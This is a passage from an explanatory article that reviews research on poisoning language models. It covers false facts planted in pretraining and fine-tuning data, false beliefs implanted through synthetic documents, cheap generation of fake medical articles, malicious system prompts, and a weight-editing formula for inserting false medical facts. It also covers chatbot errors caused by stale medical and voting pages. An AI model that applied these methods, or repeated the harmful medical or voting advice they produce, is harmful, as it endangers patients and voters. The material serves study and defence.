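These are the results for the largest model. Planting a hundred times as much text raised the shift by less than eight points before fine-tuning and made almost no difference after it. The test used only 20 questions for each of three pairs of companies, so the small differences in the last column may be due to chance.

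Most of the effect disappeared even though the amounts of planted text were large for such a narrow subject. A model of this size trained on about 52 billion tokens, so 0.1% is about 52 million tokens, all drawn from 40 short texts about one pair of companies. One-sided text comparing two companies would ordinarily be unlikely to make up that large a share of the web.

The form of the text also mattered. The results above come from texts written as dialogues between a user and an assistant, like the examples developers use in fine-tuning. Without the speaker labels, the shift was almost as large before fine-tuning, at 18.2 points, but it disappeared afterwards (−0.3 points). Most false web pages are not dialogues with a chatbot, so the results without labels are probably a better guide to their effect.

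Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, had earlier found effects that lasted. They pretrained models of up to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and tested four kinds of attack, each with planted text in 0.1% of the training data. Three attacks used triggers. The fourth, "belief manipulation", is closest to false advice because it used none. Its planted dialogues consistently gave the wrong answer to 50 factual comparisons, such as whether the Nile or the Yangtze is longer, and favoured one product in 50 others.

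The researchers then fine-tuned the models on good replies and on comparisons between better and worse ones. In both factual and product comparisons, the models still leaned towards the planted answer, even when the question was worded in ways that were not in the training text. One 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is smaller than California and gave false areas for both states as support.

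A backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests did not measurably survive. The false comparisons may have done better because safety training covers harmful requests directly, while few fine-tuning examples are likely to mention the length of the Yangtze. Zhang and colleagues also reduced the planted share to 0.001% and found a lasting effect, but only for a backdoor that produced gibberish. Neither that figure nor the 250-document figure is an estimate of the amount needed to plant a false fact.

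Graf and colleagues adapted their test from Zhang and colleagues and reused three of the older study's company pairs, but found that little of the effect remained in their larger models. The amount of planted text doesn't explain the difference. If Zhang and colleagues divided theirs evenly among the 100 comparisons, each had about a million tokens, while Graf and colleagues used 52 million for one. The reason could instead be that the studies used different fine-tuning data or different model sizes, or that half the comparisons in the older study were factual.

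Both studies compared the probabilities of prepared answers. A model can come to favour a false answer in such a test and still generate a different answer when it writes freely, so neither study shows how often a user would read the false claim.

### How firmly a model holds a false fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how a chatbot trained on false documents responds when a user doubts a wrong answer and asks it to check, and when a user never asks about the false fact directly. For each of 24 false facts, they had a language model write 40,000 documents that treated it as true, mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and further trained a chatbot with 70 billion weights on the result. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

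The chatbots used the false facts even in tasks that only touched on them. In one test they had to write code for a smart oven, and in another a web page with a recipe. Their answers to questions about bakery safety rules and maintenance budgets also fitted the false, higher baking temperature. By analogy, a model that had learned a false dose might put it into a medication schedule even if nobody asked about the dose.

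The chatbots also kept repeating most of the false facts when challenged. Telling them that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense reduced the false answers only slightly. When another model argued against a false fact over four turns, the chatbots often defended the false fact with details from the planted documents. Letting a different model reason for longer before it answered did not reliably help either. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F but still arrived at 450°F.

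The exceptions were false claims that contradict basic knowledge. A chatbot trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified the error when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law. Training on false claims about recent events had a much more consistent effect. So did training on false claims about events after the model's original training text ended, since that text contained nothing to contradict them.

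Slocum and colleagues could partly predict which false facts a model would adopt, using the probability it assigned to each one beforehand. On most of their tests, this probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between facts. A plausible falsehood starts with a higher probability, so training has to raise it less.

False answers usually became common between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens, and less plausible facts needed more. These numbers don't show how many web pages would corrupt a commercial model, because half of the training documents were about a single fact and the other half were ordinary web pages not chosen to correct it. In pretraining, true pages on the same point would compete with the false ones.

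The content of the documents mattered more than their apparent authority. Documents influenced the model more when they agreed with each other and stated the claim clearly. A wider variety of documents made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions, but it made the false fact affect more of the indirect tasks. Replacing invented people and institutions with well-known ones, or removing them, had no strong effect. A false claim might therefore not need a respected source to influence a model, although the experiment did not compare trustworthy documents with untrustworthy ones.

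Chatbots give up a false claim more easily when it comes from the prompt than when they learned it in training. Slocum and colleagues also put their false facts into system prompts written to be as convincing as possible. The chatbots used the facts in their answers but often abandoned them when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model to treat facts stated in its prompt as true. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but in longer arguments the model still abandoned the facts more readily than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. Neither experiment tested retrieved pages, but if the same holds for them, a user who questions a wrong answer is more likely to get it corrected when the error came from a search than when it came from training.

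### Which false beliefs are likely to last

Slocum and colleagues trained a finished chatbot on false facts and did not fine-tune it afterwards. Graf and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues did fine-tune their models, but they did not test whether the remaining preferences would withstand an argument. It is therefore uncertain whether a false fact picked up in pretraining would, after fine-tuning, withstand an argument as well as the ones Slocum and colleagues implanted.

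The experiments still suggest that some false claims will last longer than others. A false claim should be most likely to last if it is plausible, concerns a subject with little true text, and is repeated in many documents that agree with each other. It should also last longer if it arrives in a late update that leaves out the older, correct pages, and if later fine-tuning does not cover the subject.

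A great deal of text would contradict a denial of a well-documented massacre, though less would contradict a denial of a little-known event. False documents could much more easily change what a model says about a small town's ballot deadline, because the date changes with each election, few pages mention it, and a date three days later looks just as plausible. A wrong number for the toddler's dose can also look as plausible as the right one, but many more pages give the correct figure for a common medicine, so false text would need to make up a much larger part of what the model learns about that medicine.

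## Dangerous medical advice

A very small amount of false text can damage a language model's medical answers, even though the web holds far more reliable text about medicine than about a small town's ballot deadline. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on a public corpus in which they had replaced some of the text with false medical articles. The models became more likely to produce harmful medical statements even when the false articles made up only 0.001% of the training tokens, or one in 100,000.

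### False articles in pretraining data

The corpus, The Pile, combines 22 collections of text. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* classes seven of them, including Common Crawl, as vulnerable because anyone can add text without an expert or moderator checking it. Most mentions of medical terms are in two stable collections of biomedical research, both run by the US National Library of Medicine, but a significant share is in Common Crawl. Nobody can plant anything in the books of Project Gutenberg, another stable collection, but they were all published before 1919 and their medical advice may be a century out of date.

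Depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most common medical terms in The Pile, and the names of specific medicines are among the rarest. There are therefore fewer true statements to offset a false claim about a rarely mentioned medicine.

The researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, write the false articles, and OpenAI's safeguards did not prevent this. They produced 150,000 articles within 24 hours, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, and paid less than $100 for every 50,000. One article was an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia, according to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where the team's leader is a neurosurgeon.

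In the first experiments, the researchers trained one clean model and six poisoned ones, each with 1.3 billion weights, on 31.4 billion tokens apiece. False articles about general medicine, medications or neurosurgery made up 0.5% or 1% of the poisoned models' training text. Both shares are large amounts of text, since 1% is 314 million tokens. The 50,000 articles on one field contain only about 30 million, so a model poisoned in a single field at 1% would have been trained on each article about ten times.

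The researchers then trained models with 4 billion weights on about 100 billion tokens and lowered the dose. The smallest share that significantly increased harmful output was 0.001%, in a test with false articles about vaccines. The arithmetic is simple:

2,000 articles × 500 tokens = 1,000,000 tokens

1,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000,000 = 0.00001 = 0.001%

The supplement gives an average length of 600 tokens, so about 1,700 articles would be enough. Producing either number of articles would cost only a few dollars.

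To measure the harm, the researchers gave the models short openings, such as the name of a vaccine followed by the word "risks", and let them continue. They then read hundreds of the resulting passages and judged whether each could harm a patient.

### What the 4.8% means

Futurism quotes the paper's main result, that the million false tokens "led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". It is unclear from the quote whether the rate of harmful passages rose by 4.8 percent of its earlier level or by 4.8 percentage points.

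The 4.8% increase in harmful passages is more likely to be in percentage points than relative. Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* reports that over 7% of answers were harmful at this dose. A relative increase would have raised the rate only from about 7.0% to 7.3%, and the researchers would have needed tens of thousands of passages from each model to distinguish that from chance. They found a significant increase after reading hundreds, which would be enough to detect a rise of 4.8 points, from between 2 and 3% to just over 7%. If the rise was that large, the false articles roughly tripled the rate of harmful passages, although more than nine in ten passages were still harmless. The clean model would have produced some harmful passages too, so not every harmful statement from a poisoned model comes from the planted articles.

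### How far the result carries

The researchers put the false articles directly into the training text, so the result doesn't account for the chance that a crawler misses an article or a filter removes it. They poisoned only small base models that they had trained themselves, although NYU Langone describes GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 as targets of the attack. Fine-tuning the small models into chatbots might have weakened the effect, as it did in the experiments with rival companies.

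A 0.001% share may also have a different effect outside this experiment, because the effect should depend on how much The Pile contains about vaccines. The same million tokens should have a larger effect if they were all about a rare medicine, and a smaller one if they were spread across all of medicine.

Alber and colleagues estimate, in a passage Kowatek quotes, that a similar attack on the largest LLaMA 2 model would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. LLaMA 2 trained on 2 trillion tokens, so 40,000 articles of 500 tokens each would again be 0.001% of the corpus. The estimate assumes that an attacker has to keep this share constant as the corpus grows. Backdoor attacks did not require a constant share, but the assumption is sensible for a false claim when the corpus also contains true statements that contradict it. The experiment did not test this assumption on a larger corpus.

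Other work makes an effect from only 2,000 articles plausible. Slocum and colleagues usually needed at least that many documents to implant a single false fact, and the vaccine articles raised the rate of harmful passages by a few points at most.

Alber and colleagues also tried three simple remedies, none of which significantly reduced the harmful output. They added an instruction to keep to evidence-based medicine, gave the model the most relevant of 23 million research abstracts before each answer, and fine-tuned a more heavily poisoned model, with 0.1% false text, on 16,407 medical questions and answers. The first two failures are less worrying because a base model has not been trained to follow instructions or to make good use of a document in its prompt. The retrieval test was also small, with no more than 30 openings, so it could easily have missed a moderate improvement. The researchers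 warn that a finished chatbot might respond differently.

They had more success with a program that checks a model's statements against a database of medical relationships. This check is especially important because the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests.

### Poisoned fine-tuning

A hospital or software company that wants a medical chatbot will seldom pretrain a model and is more likely to fine-tune an existing one on medical examples, so a supplier of bad examples could corrupt the chatbot at that point. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) used notes about real hospital patients to test this on three tasks: advising on vaccination, choosing diagnostic tests and prescribing medicines.

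For each task, the researchers generated one set of ordinary answers and one of harmful answers. The harmful answers discouraged vaccination, ordered unnecessary scans or combined medicines that are dangerous together. They fine-tuned some copies of each model on the ordinary answers and others on the harmful ones, then asked every copy about patient notes. The table shows how often two of the models gave each kind of advice.

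| Advice | GPT-4o, clean examples | GPT-4o, poisoned examples | Llama 3.3 70B, clean examples | Llama 3.3 70B, poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% | 100.0% | 12.9% |
| Recommends a dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| Orders an ultrasound | 49.5% | 97.0% | 36.3% | 100.0% |
| Orders a CT scan | 75.0% | 92.0% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| Orders an X-ray | 71.5% | 98.0% | 87.6% | 100.0% |
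| Orders an MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% | 46.8% | 98.0% |

The right baseline for a poisoned model is the same model fine-tuned on clean examples, because fine-tuning changes the answers even when the examples are good. Llama 2 70B, for instance, recommended the vaccine to 8.0% of patients before fine-tuning, 86.6% after fine-tuning on clean examples, and 2.5% after poisoning. Comparing the poisoned model with the original would have hidden most of the damage.

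These effects are far larger than those of the vaccine articles in pretraining, but far more of the training data was harmful. Yang and colleagues say that the attack needs a substantial number of poisoned examples. When they mixed harmful and ordinary answers, bad advice became more common as the harmful share grew, and for CT scans and X-rays the effect levelled off only when about 75% of the examples were harmful. Someone who supplies the whole collection could therefore achieve the effects shown in the table, but an outsider who slips a few bad answers into a large, mostly sound collection should achieve much less.

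Llama 3.3 was more vulnerable than the older Llama 2 models, and GPT-4o was no more robust than the older GPT-4. The poisoned models also gave similar bad advice about patients from a different collection of case summaries, so they had not merely memorised answers about one hospital's patients.

The researchers got comparable results without any training by putting malicious instructions in the prompt. GPT-4o recommended dangerous drug combinations in 61.2% of cases with these instructions and in 1.0% without them. Someone who writes a medical chatbot's system prompt can therefore do about as much damage as someone who supplies its fine-tuning examples.

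### Changing the weights directly

An attacker who has a copy of the model can corrupt it without planting any documents. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) changed individual medical facts in a model by altering about 1.1% of its weights. They distinguish this from data poisoning because it leaves the training data unchanged.

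The method relies on the way some layers of a language model seem to store facts. A layer of this kind receives a list of numbers, k, that represents a subject such as insulin. It multiplies k by a table of weights, W, and the result steers the model towards a fact about the subject, for example that insulin treats high blood sugar. The attacker first works out which result, v, would steer the model towards the false fact instead, for example that insulin treats low blood sugar, a mistake that could kill a patient. The attacker then changes the table. In simplified form:

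W(new) = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ, with u chosen so that uᵀk = 1

Multiplying the new table by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, so the model now produces the false fact about insulin. For the numbers x that represent another subject, the output changes by (v − Wk)uᵀx. A good choice of u makes uᵀx close to zero for most other subjects, so the model's other knowledge stays almost the same.

Han and colleagues edited 1,025 false medical facts into language models. On average, the correct completion became less likely and the false one much more likely, even when the researchers reworded the prompt. The edits also affected related answers. After one edit, a model presented nitroprusside, which lowers blood pressure, as a treatment for high blood sugar in several contexts. In another test, the researchers wrote false statements to match 1,048 questions from the US medical licensing exam and edited them into a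 version of Llama 3. The edited model's answers differed from the original's 36.0% of the time, though some of the original answers may already have been wrong.

In their comparison, editing planted the false facts more reliably than fine-tuning on the same statements and disturbed unrelated answers less. But the attacker needs access to the weights. For a commercial chatbot, that would take an insider or a break-in, so its users otherwise have little to fear from this method. Hospitals are more exposed. Han and colleagues expect them to prefer models they can run on their own computers, for privacy reasons, and many such models come from public repositories where anyone can upload an altered version. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes a demonstration called PoisonGPT, which used an edited version of the model GPT-J on one of these repositories,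 the Hugging Face Hub, to show how unsuspecting users might adopt it.

### Guidance that has expired

Poisoned articles, poisoned examples and edited weights all require an attacker. Medical guidance also becomes wrong without one, because recommendations change and old documents stay online. For example, doctors used to routinely give beta-blockers after a heart attack even if the heart still pumped normally, and vitamin D with calcium to prevent fractures. Both standard recommendations were later withdrawn or narrowed.

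*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 such reversals, 87 of them in medicine and the rest in law, software and online platform rules. It calls this "poisoning" although nobody plants the documents. They were correct when written, and the harm comes from using them after they are out of date.

A model can learn outdated guidance from its training text. When medical guidance had been reversed several years earlier, nearly all of the 12 models in the main test gave the current answer almost every time. They did worse on recent reversals, with GPT-4o falling from 100% to 76% and Claude Opus 4.5 from 100% to 87%. The recent questions may also have been harder, so outdated training text may not explain the whole difference.

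Searching for current documents is the usual remedy, and it works when the search finds them. In a test of six open models, a current document brought four to the right answer on all 87 medical questions and the other two to 86. An outdated document was almost as persuasive. Ahmed and colleagues measured this with a rate that leaves out questions the model would have got wrong anyway:

rate = (answers that the outdated document made wrong) ÷ (answers that were correct without it)

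GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, could already give the current recommendation in all 83 medical cases, but a single outdated document made it give a different answer in 74 of them (89%).

That figure includes unclear answers as well as those that endorsed the old recommendation, so GPT-5.5 did not necessarily follow the superseded guidance in all 74. The result also depends heavily on the prompt, and the researchers do not specify which one they used for GPT-5.5. In their main tests, they told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with what the model had learned, and they presented the outdated recommendation as the most current one. Under those conditions, the two largest open models had rates of 85% and 91%, close to GPT-5.5's.

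To measure the instruction's effect, the researchers varied it for two small open models and labelled the document only with its year. Without the instruction, the outdated document overturned 30% of the correct medical answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 37% of those from Qwen2.5 7B. With it, the rates were 66% and 75%. A hospital might well give its chatbot this kind of instruction so that it answers from the hospital's own guidelines and makes up less, but this would also make the chatbot more likely to repeat an outdated guideline that the hospital forgot to remove.

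Each of these tests gave the model one short document. A real search usually returns several, and a current page among them might correct the outdated one. The rates therefore apply to cases where the model receives only an outdated document, and they don't measure how often patients encounter such cases.

In another test, a date on the document was rarely enough to make the models change their answer after a recommendation was reversed. The researchers asked about each of 50 reversals twice, giving the model the same old document but a different current date. The recommendation still applied on the first date but not on the second. Qwen2.5 72B switched from the old answer to the new one in only 6 of the 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B in 7. When the prompt also stated when the recommendation had stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50 cases and Llama in 47. Llama also switched in all 50 when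 the information was in a small table. Smaller models improved much less.

An old medical guideline that stays online with only its publication date can mislead a chatbot. Publishers could probably prevent this mistake in large models by clearly noting the date the guideline ended. Sorting search results by date helps less. A program that favoured newer documents lowered GPT-4o's rate of such mistakes in medicine from 62.1% to 52.9% when the dates were accurate, but it never chose the current document when the dates were wrong.

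### From a false page to a patient

The experiments end with the model's answer. Whether that answer harms anyone depends on what happens next, and a hypothetical case can show where someone might intervene.

A 74-year-old woman takes an anticoagulant, a medicine that slows blood clotting. The drug is new, and few web pages discuss it. Her knee hurts, and she wonders whether she can take ibuprofen, an over-the-counter painkiller. Ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding in people who take anticoagulants. But a writer for a health website has misread a clinical trial and published an article claiming that the new drug, unlike older anticoagulants, is safe to combine with ibuprofen. Several other sites copy the article.

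An editor with medical training could stop the error before publication. If nobody does, the copies may end up in a training set, and a model could well learn the claim, since little other text contradicts it. The developer could prevent this by including the official product information for new medicines in the training text, or by having the chatbot look it up whenever someone asks about combining two medicines.

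The woman asks the chatbot, which answers that a low dose is fine. She doubts this and asks again, but the chatbot learned the claim in training and defends it.

The label is the next safeguard. Ibuprofen packaging normally tells people on blood thinners to speak to a doctor or pharmacist first, and the blood thinner's own leaflet should warn about painkillers of this type. Corrupted training data doesn't change either warning. But the woman may have asked the chatbot to avoid reading the leaflet, or she may believe that its answer overrides a general warning because it was about her own medicine.

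A pharmacist can stop the error by asking the patient what else she takes, but not if the patient buys the ibuprofen in a supermarket or already has some at home. If a doctor prescribes a stronger painkiller of the same type instead, the pharmacist will probably see both medicines in the patient's record, and the pharmacy's software should flag the combination.

The software is a good safeguard because it works from a maintained list of interactions. A pharmacy that relied on a general chatbot instead would lose much of that protection. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison of GPT-4 with three established checking programs, using the medication lists of real patients. The established method found 280 clinically relevant interactions and GPT-4 found 80. For a dangerous group of interactions that can disturb the heart's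 rhythm, the numbers were 85 and 8, though GPT-4 found 19 when researchers asked specifically about that group. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may do better. There is no sign that false documents caused the omissions, so a chatbot can miss a dangerous combination even without corrupted data.

The last chance to catch the error is at the next appointment, where a doctor or nurse could notice unusual bruising or a low blood count and ask about painkillers. This depends on the patient's record being complete, and chatbots now help to write these records. Artsi and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 summarised 100 emergency department visits for the patients' discharge papers. Only 33% of the summaries were free of errors, and 47% left out clinically relevant information. If the woman had mentioned ibuprofen during an earlier visit, the note might not include it.

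The clinician might also ask a chatbot about the combination. If it is the same model, or another one trained on the same copied articles, it could repeat the wrong answer, which would then look like a second opinion. The label, the pharmacist and the clinician protect the woman as long as their information comes from other sources.

Doctors may not always question what a model tells them. Artsi and colleagues describe a randomised trial with 50 physicians in which a language model did well on its own but did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnoses. They also report that clinicians who saw a model's list of possible diagnoses tended to settle on narrower lists, which raises the concern that clinicians rely too much on the model.

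The toddler from the earlier example has fewer safeguards. A parent measuring out a liquid painkiller at night has no pharmacist or doctor at hand, and the label on the bottle may be the only way to catch the chatbot's error. The label gives a much lower dose for a small child than the chatbot did, but a parent who trusts the chatbot may not read it.

Labels and pharmacists offer no protection when the harmful advice is to do nothing. If a chatbot persuades a parent to skip a vaccination, as the poisoned models in the fine-tuning experiment might, the parent won't buy a medicine or read its leaflet. Only a clinician who notices the missing vaccination and brings it up could correct the mistake, and only if the family comes to an appointment.

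## Wrong guidance on how to vote

In the United States, the rules for casting a vote depend on where the voter lives, and many change from one election to the next, whereas the safe dose of a common medicine is the same in every town and seldom changes. *AI and Elections* (2026), a study by States United, an American non-profit that works to protect elections, lists registration deadlines, postal ballot procedures and polling places among the details that vary by state, county or precinct and change with every election cycle. Few web pages describe each current rule, and pages with the previous rule often stay online.

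Arizona changed two such dates. It moved its 2026 primary from 4 August to 21 July, and it changed the deadline for voters to confirm a postal ballot signature that doesn't match the one on file. Voters used to have five business days after an election that included a federal office, but a temporary law changed this to five calendar days for elections from 2024 to 2026. After the vote on Tuesday 3 November 2026, the deadline was therefore Sunday 8 November instead of Tuesday 10 November. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six models on the signature rule in English and Spanish in June 2026. Five gave the old deadline at least once. Because the law is temporary, pages that give the old deadline may become correct again after 2026.

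### A deadline that moved

Suppose the voter from the earlier example lives in a county that used to count postal ballots if they arrived by the Friday after Election Day. For 2026, the county moves the deadline to Election Day, a Tuesday. (State law usually sets this date, but using a county keeps the example small.) Twelve web pages from earlier elections, including old county notices, a leaflet and some local news stories, still give the Friday deadline, while four new pages give the Tuesday one.

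If the model's training text ended before the change, the model has seen only the Friday. If the text includes all sixteen pages and the model treats them as evidence about the same deadline, the probability of the wrong day settles near its share of the pages, as in the formula for competing dates:

12 ÷ 16 = 75%

The old pages may weigh more than that, since copies from several years of crawls can end up in the training text. If each old page appears ten times in the training text and each new page twice, the probability of the Friday becomes:

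(12 × 10) ÷ (12 × 10 + 4 × 2) = 120 ÷ 128 ≈ 94%

So far nobody has published anything false. If somebody now publishes four pages claiming that the Friday deadline still applies in 2026, and each page again counts once, Friday's share rises from 75% to 80% (16 of 20 pages). The false pages hardly matter, because the model would have given the wrong day without them.

The false pages would have much more effect on a model that has learned to distinguish elections by year. Asked about 2026, such a model would ignore the twelve old pages and answer Tuesday, based on the four new ones. Four false pages about 2026 would raise the Friday to 50%, and six would raise it to 60%. Ignoring outdated pages therefore doesn't protect a model from false ones, and a handful of false pages could change its answer.

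In retrieval, the number of pages matters less than which ones the search returns. Suppose that the system reads five pages and picks them at random. Without the false pages, the chance that all five give the Friday is:

(12 × 11 × 10 × 9 × 8) ÷ (16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12) ≈ 18%

With the four false pages, 16 of the 20 pages are wrong, and the same calculation gives about 28%. In the remaining cases, the model receives at least one correct page, but usually more wrong pages than correct ones, and has to choose between them.

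A real search engine ranks pages and would probably put the county's own website near the top. That helps the voter if the first result is the new notice, but a model that receives only the old one may follow it, as models often did in the tests with withdrawn medical guidance. For this reason, de la Fuente and colleagues advise election offices to check their own sites for stale pages, outdated PDFs and unarchived material from earlier elections. If the county and the local newspapers took down all twelve old pages, the search could no longer return them, but the false pages would then make up half of those left. The model's weights would still favour the Friday until the developer retrained it.

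No published experiment seems to have poisoned a model's training data with false voting procedures, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism. The closest evidence comes from the experiments that trained chatbots on invented facts. The chatbots learned false claims most reliably when the claims concerned events after the original training text ended, as a false claim about a newly changed deadline would.

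### Easy questions and hard ones

Chatbots have given wrong voting information since before they could routinely search the web. In January 2024 a group of more than 40 election officials and AI experts put 26 voter questions to five models and rated the 130 answers. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024), published by one of the organisers, reports that most raters judged 51% of the answers inaccurate. OpenAI's GPT-4 did best, but the group's own report, AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024), counts one in five of GPT-4's answers as inaccurate.

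All five models gave wrong answers to a question about how to register to vote in Nevada. The state has allowed registration on election day since 2019, but four models gave a deadline weeks before it. The fifth, Meta's Llama 2, mentioned same-day registration but wrongly listed proof of residency as a requirement, when a driving licence is enough. Nevada's secretary of state, who took part in the test, said that a person who relied on the chatbots close to the election would never have voted.

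The Nevada rule was more than four years old by then, so the mistake is unlikely to be due to training text that ended before the rule took effect. Older pages about Nevada may have outnumbered newer ones, or pages about the many states that close registration early may have influenced the answer. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

Later tests found error rates from zero to about 40%, with the lowest rates on simple questions. In the autumn of 2025, States United collected 497 answers from ChatGPT and from the AI summaries above Google's search results to questions about how to register and when the primary and general elections are in six states. States United counted an answer as inaccurate if any claim in it contradicted the state's official election website. By that standard, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's were inaccurate, or about 38 answers in all.

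In January and February 2026 the researchers collected another 402 answers, using a longer list of questions and asking mostly about three of the six states. They found no inaccurate answers. This is weaker evidence of improvement for Google than for ChatGPT, because in early February Google began replacing its summaries for many election questions with lists of links, which contain no claims that could be wrong. All 79 answers from one test account were lists of links. ChatGPT kept writing full answers, but the two rounds are still hard to compare because the questions and states changed.

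The researchers also counted incomplete answers separately from inaccurate ones. When they asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers. A voter might well call such a list wrong, but the 0% inaccuracy rate does not include these omissions.

De la Fuente and colleagues designed a harder test. They chose ten states partly because those states had recently changed their rules or were fighting over them in court. After consulting current and former election officials, they wrote 15 practical questions for each state, seven standard and eight about the state's own procedures. They asked each question once in English and once in Spanish, with web search switched on. The six models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark.

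Before scoring, the researchers compiled a full answer to every question from official sources. A language model flagged possible mistakes, and seven analysts put each chatbot answer into a category. They classed an answer as incomplete if its core was correct but a voter who followed it could still fail, for instance by skipping a required step. Of the 900 English answers, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete, and 12% were outdated or inaccurate. GPT-5.5 gave a fully correct answer 89% of the time and Muse Spark 61%. Two of Muse Spark's answers put Election Day on 4 November, a day late.

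In Spanish, only 55% of the answers were accurate and complete, and 18% were outdated or inaccurate. Most of the difference came from missing details. When the researchers asked whether people could vote by mail, 42% of the Spanish answers were fully correct, 35 percentage points lower than in English.

### Why the highest rates are so high

Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, reported the highest error rates of 2026. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes the start-up's May test, in which researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about politics, healthcare, foreign affairs and other news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Grok's rate was nearly 52%, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*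 (2026).

Forum AI's test covered news in general, so its election questions were not limited to how to vote. Human experts judged more than 12,500 answers, as one of them explains in Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*. That newsletter's subtitle gives a failure rate of 90%, but this is not a rate of factual errors, because it also includes answers with a partisan slant or poor sources, such as a foreign state-controlled outlet.

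Counting every answer with at least one error also penalises long answers. Suppose that each claim in an answer has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance of at least one error is then:

5 claims: 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%

20 claims: 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

A test that elicits long answers about candidates and policies could therefore produce three times as many faulty answers as a test of simple dates, even if the individual claims were equally reliable. In the 2024 results, inaccurate answers were longer on average than accurate ones, which fits this pattern.

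Forum AI repeated the exercise with eight models shortly before the midterms and found an error in almost 40% of answers. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* (2026) adds that the models did worse on voting logistics than on candidates, so length and difficult political subjects can't fully explain the errors. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, for example, gave Election Day, 3 November, as the last day to request a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, a week after the real deadline. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) points out that AFP did not report how many questions Forum AI asked or how it scored the answers, which makes the 40% figure hard to assess.

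An October test found a lower figure for voting logistics alone. The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) had researchers put real voters' questions to seven chatbots and search products. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could make a voter miss a deadline, show up on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. In one case, Claude gave Michigan deadlines for online and mail registration that were later than the real ones.

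| Test | Questions | What counts as an error | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof News, January 2024 | 26 voter questions | Most raters found the answer inaccurate | 51% |
| States United, autumn 2025 | Registration and election dates in six states | Any claim that contradicts the official site | 6.9% (Google), 8.2% (ChatGPT) |
| States United, winter 2026 | A longer list, mostly in three states | Any claim that contradicts the official site | 0% |
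| Forum AI, May 2026, in Bloomberg | Election questions in a test about news | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | 15 practical questions for each of ten states | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% (English), 18% (Spanish) |
| IFPG, October 2026, in NPR | How to vote | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |

The June and October tests are the best guide to procedural questions in 2026 because they separate procedure from other subjects and use similar definitions. Their results are close, at 12% and 13.9%, but neither figure is a national average. The June test used states with unsettled rules, and both figures depend heavily on which products the researchers included.

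Ordinary users might not have seen the same answers. Both groups queried at least some models through APIs, which may lack safeguards that the companies build into their own apps. Anthropic raised this objection to the October test. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API with those on the website and found them similar.

### Old rules, careless pages and missing details

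About half of the wrong English answers in the ten-state test were outdated. DeepSeek V4 Pro referred to election dates from 2024 in 15 answers, and in 36 it wrote as if the current election cycle were 2025. Models often said that an absentee voter's witness in Minnesota must be a notary or a registered voter in the state, although any adult US citizen has been allowed to be a witness since 2024. All six models told Pennsylvania voters, in at least one language, that officials could reject a ballot solely because the date on the envelope was missing or wrong. A court had ruled in 2025 that they could not.

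When all the models make the same mistake, the cause is more likely to be the available text than a weakness in one model. In Arizona, even GPT-5.5 gave fully correct answers only 70% of the time, and the gap between the best and worst models was fairly small. de la Fuente and colleagues infer from this that current information was hard to find. In Ohio, the models ranged from 30% to 83%, which suggests that the information was available but some models handled it badly. Some, for example, oversimplified what happens when a voter who has moved goes to the wrong polling place.

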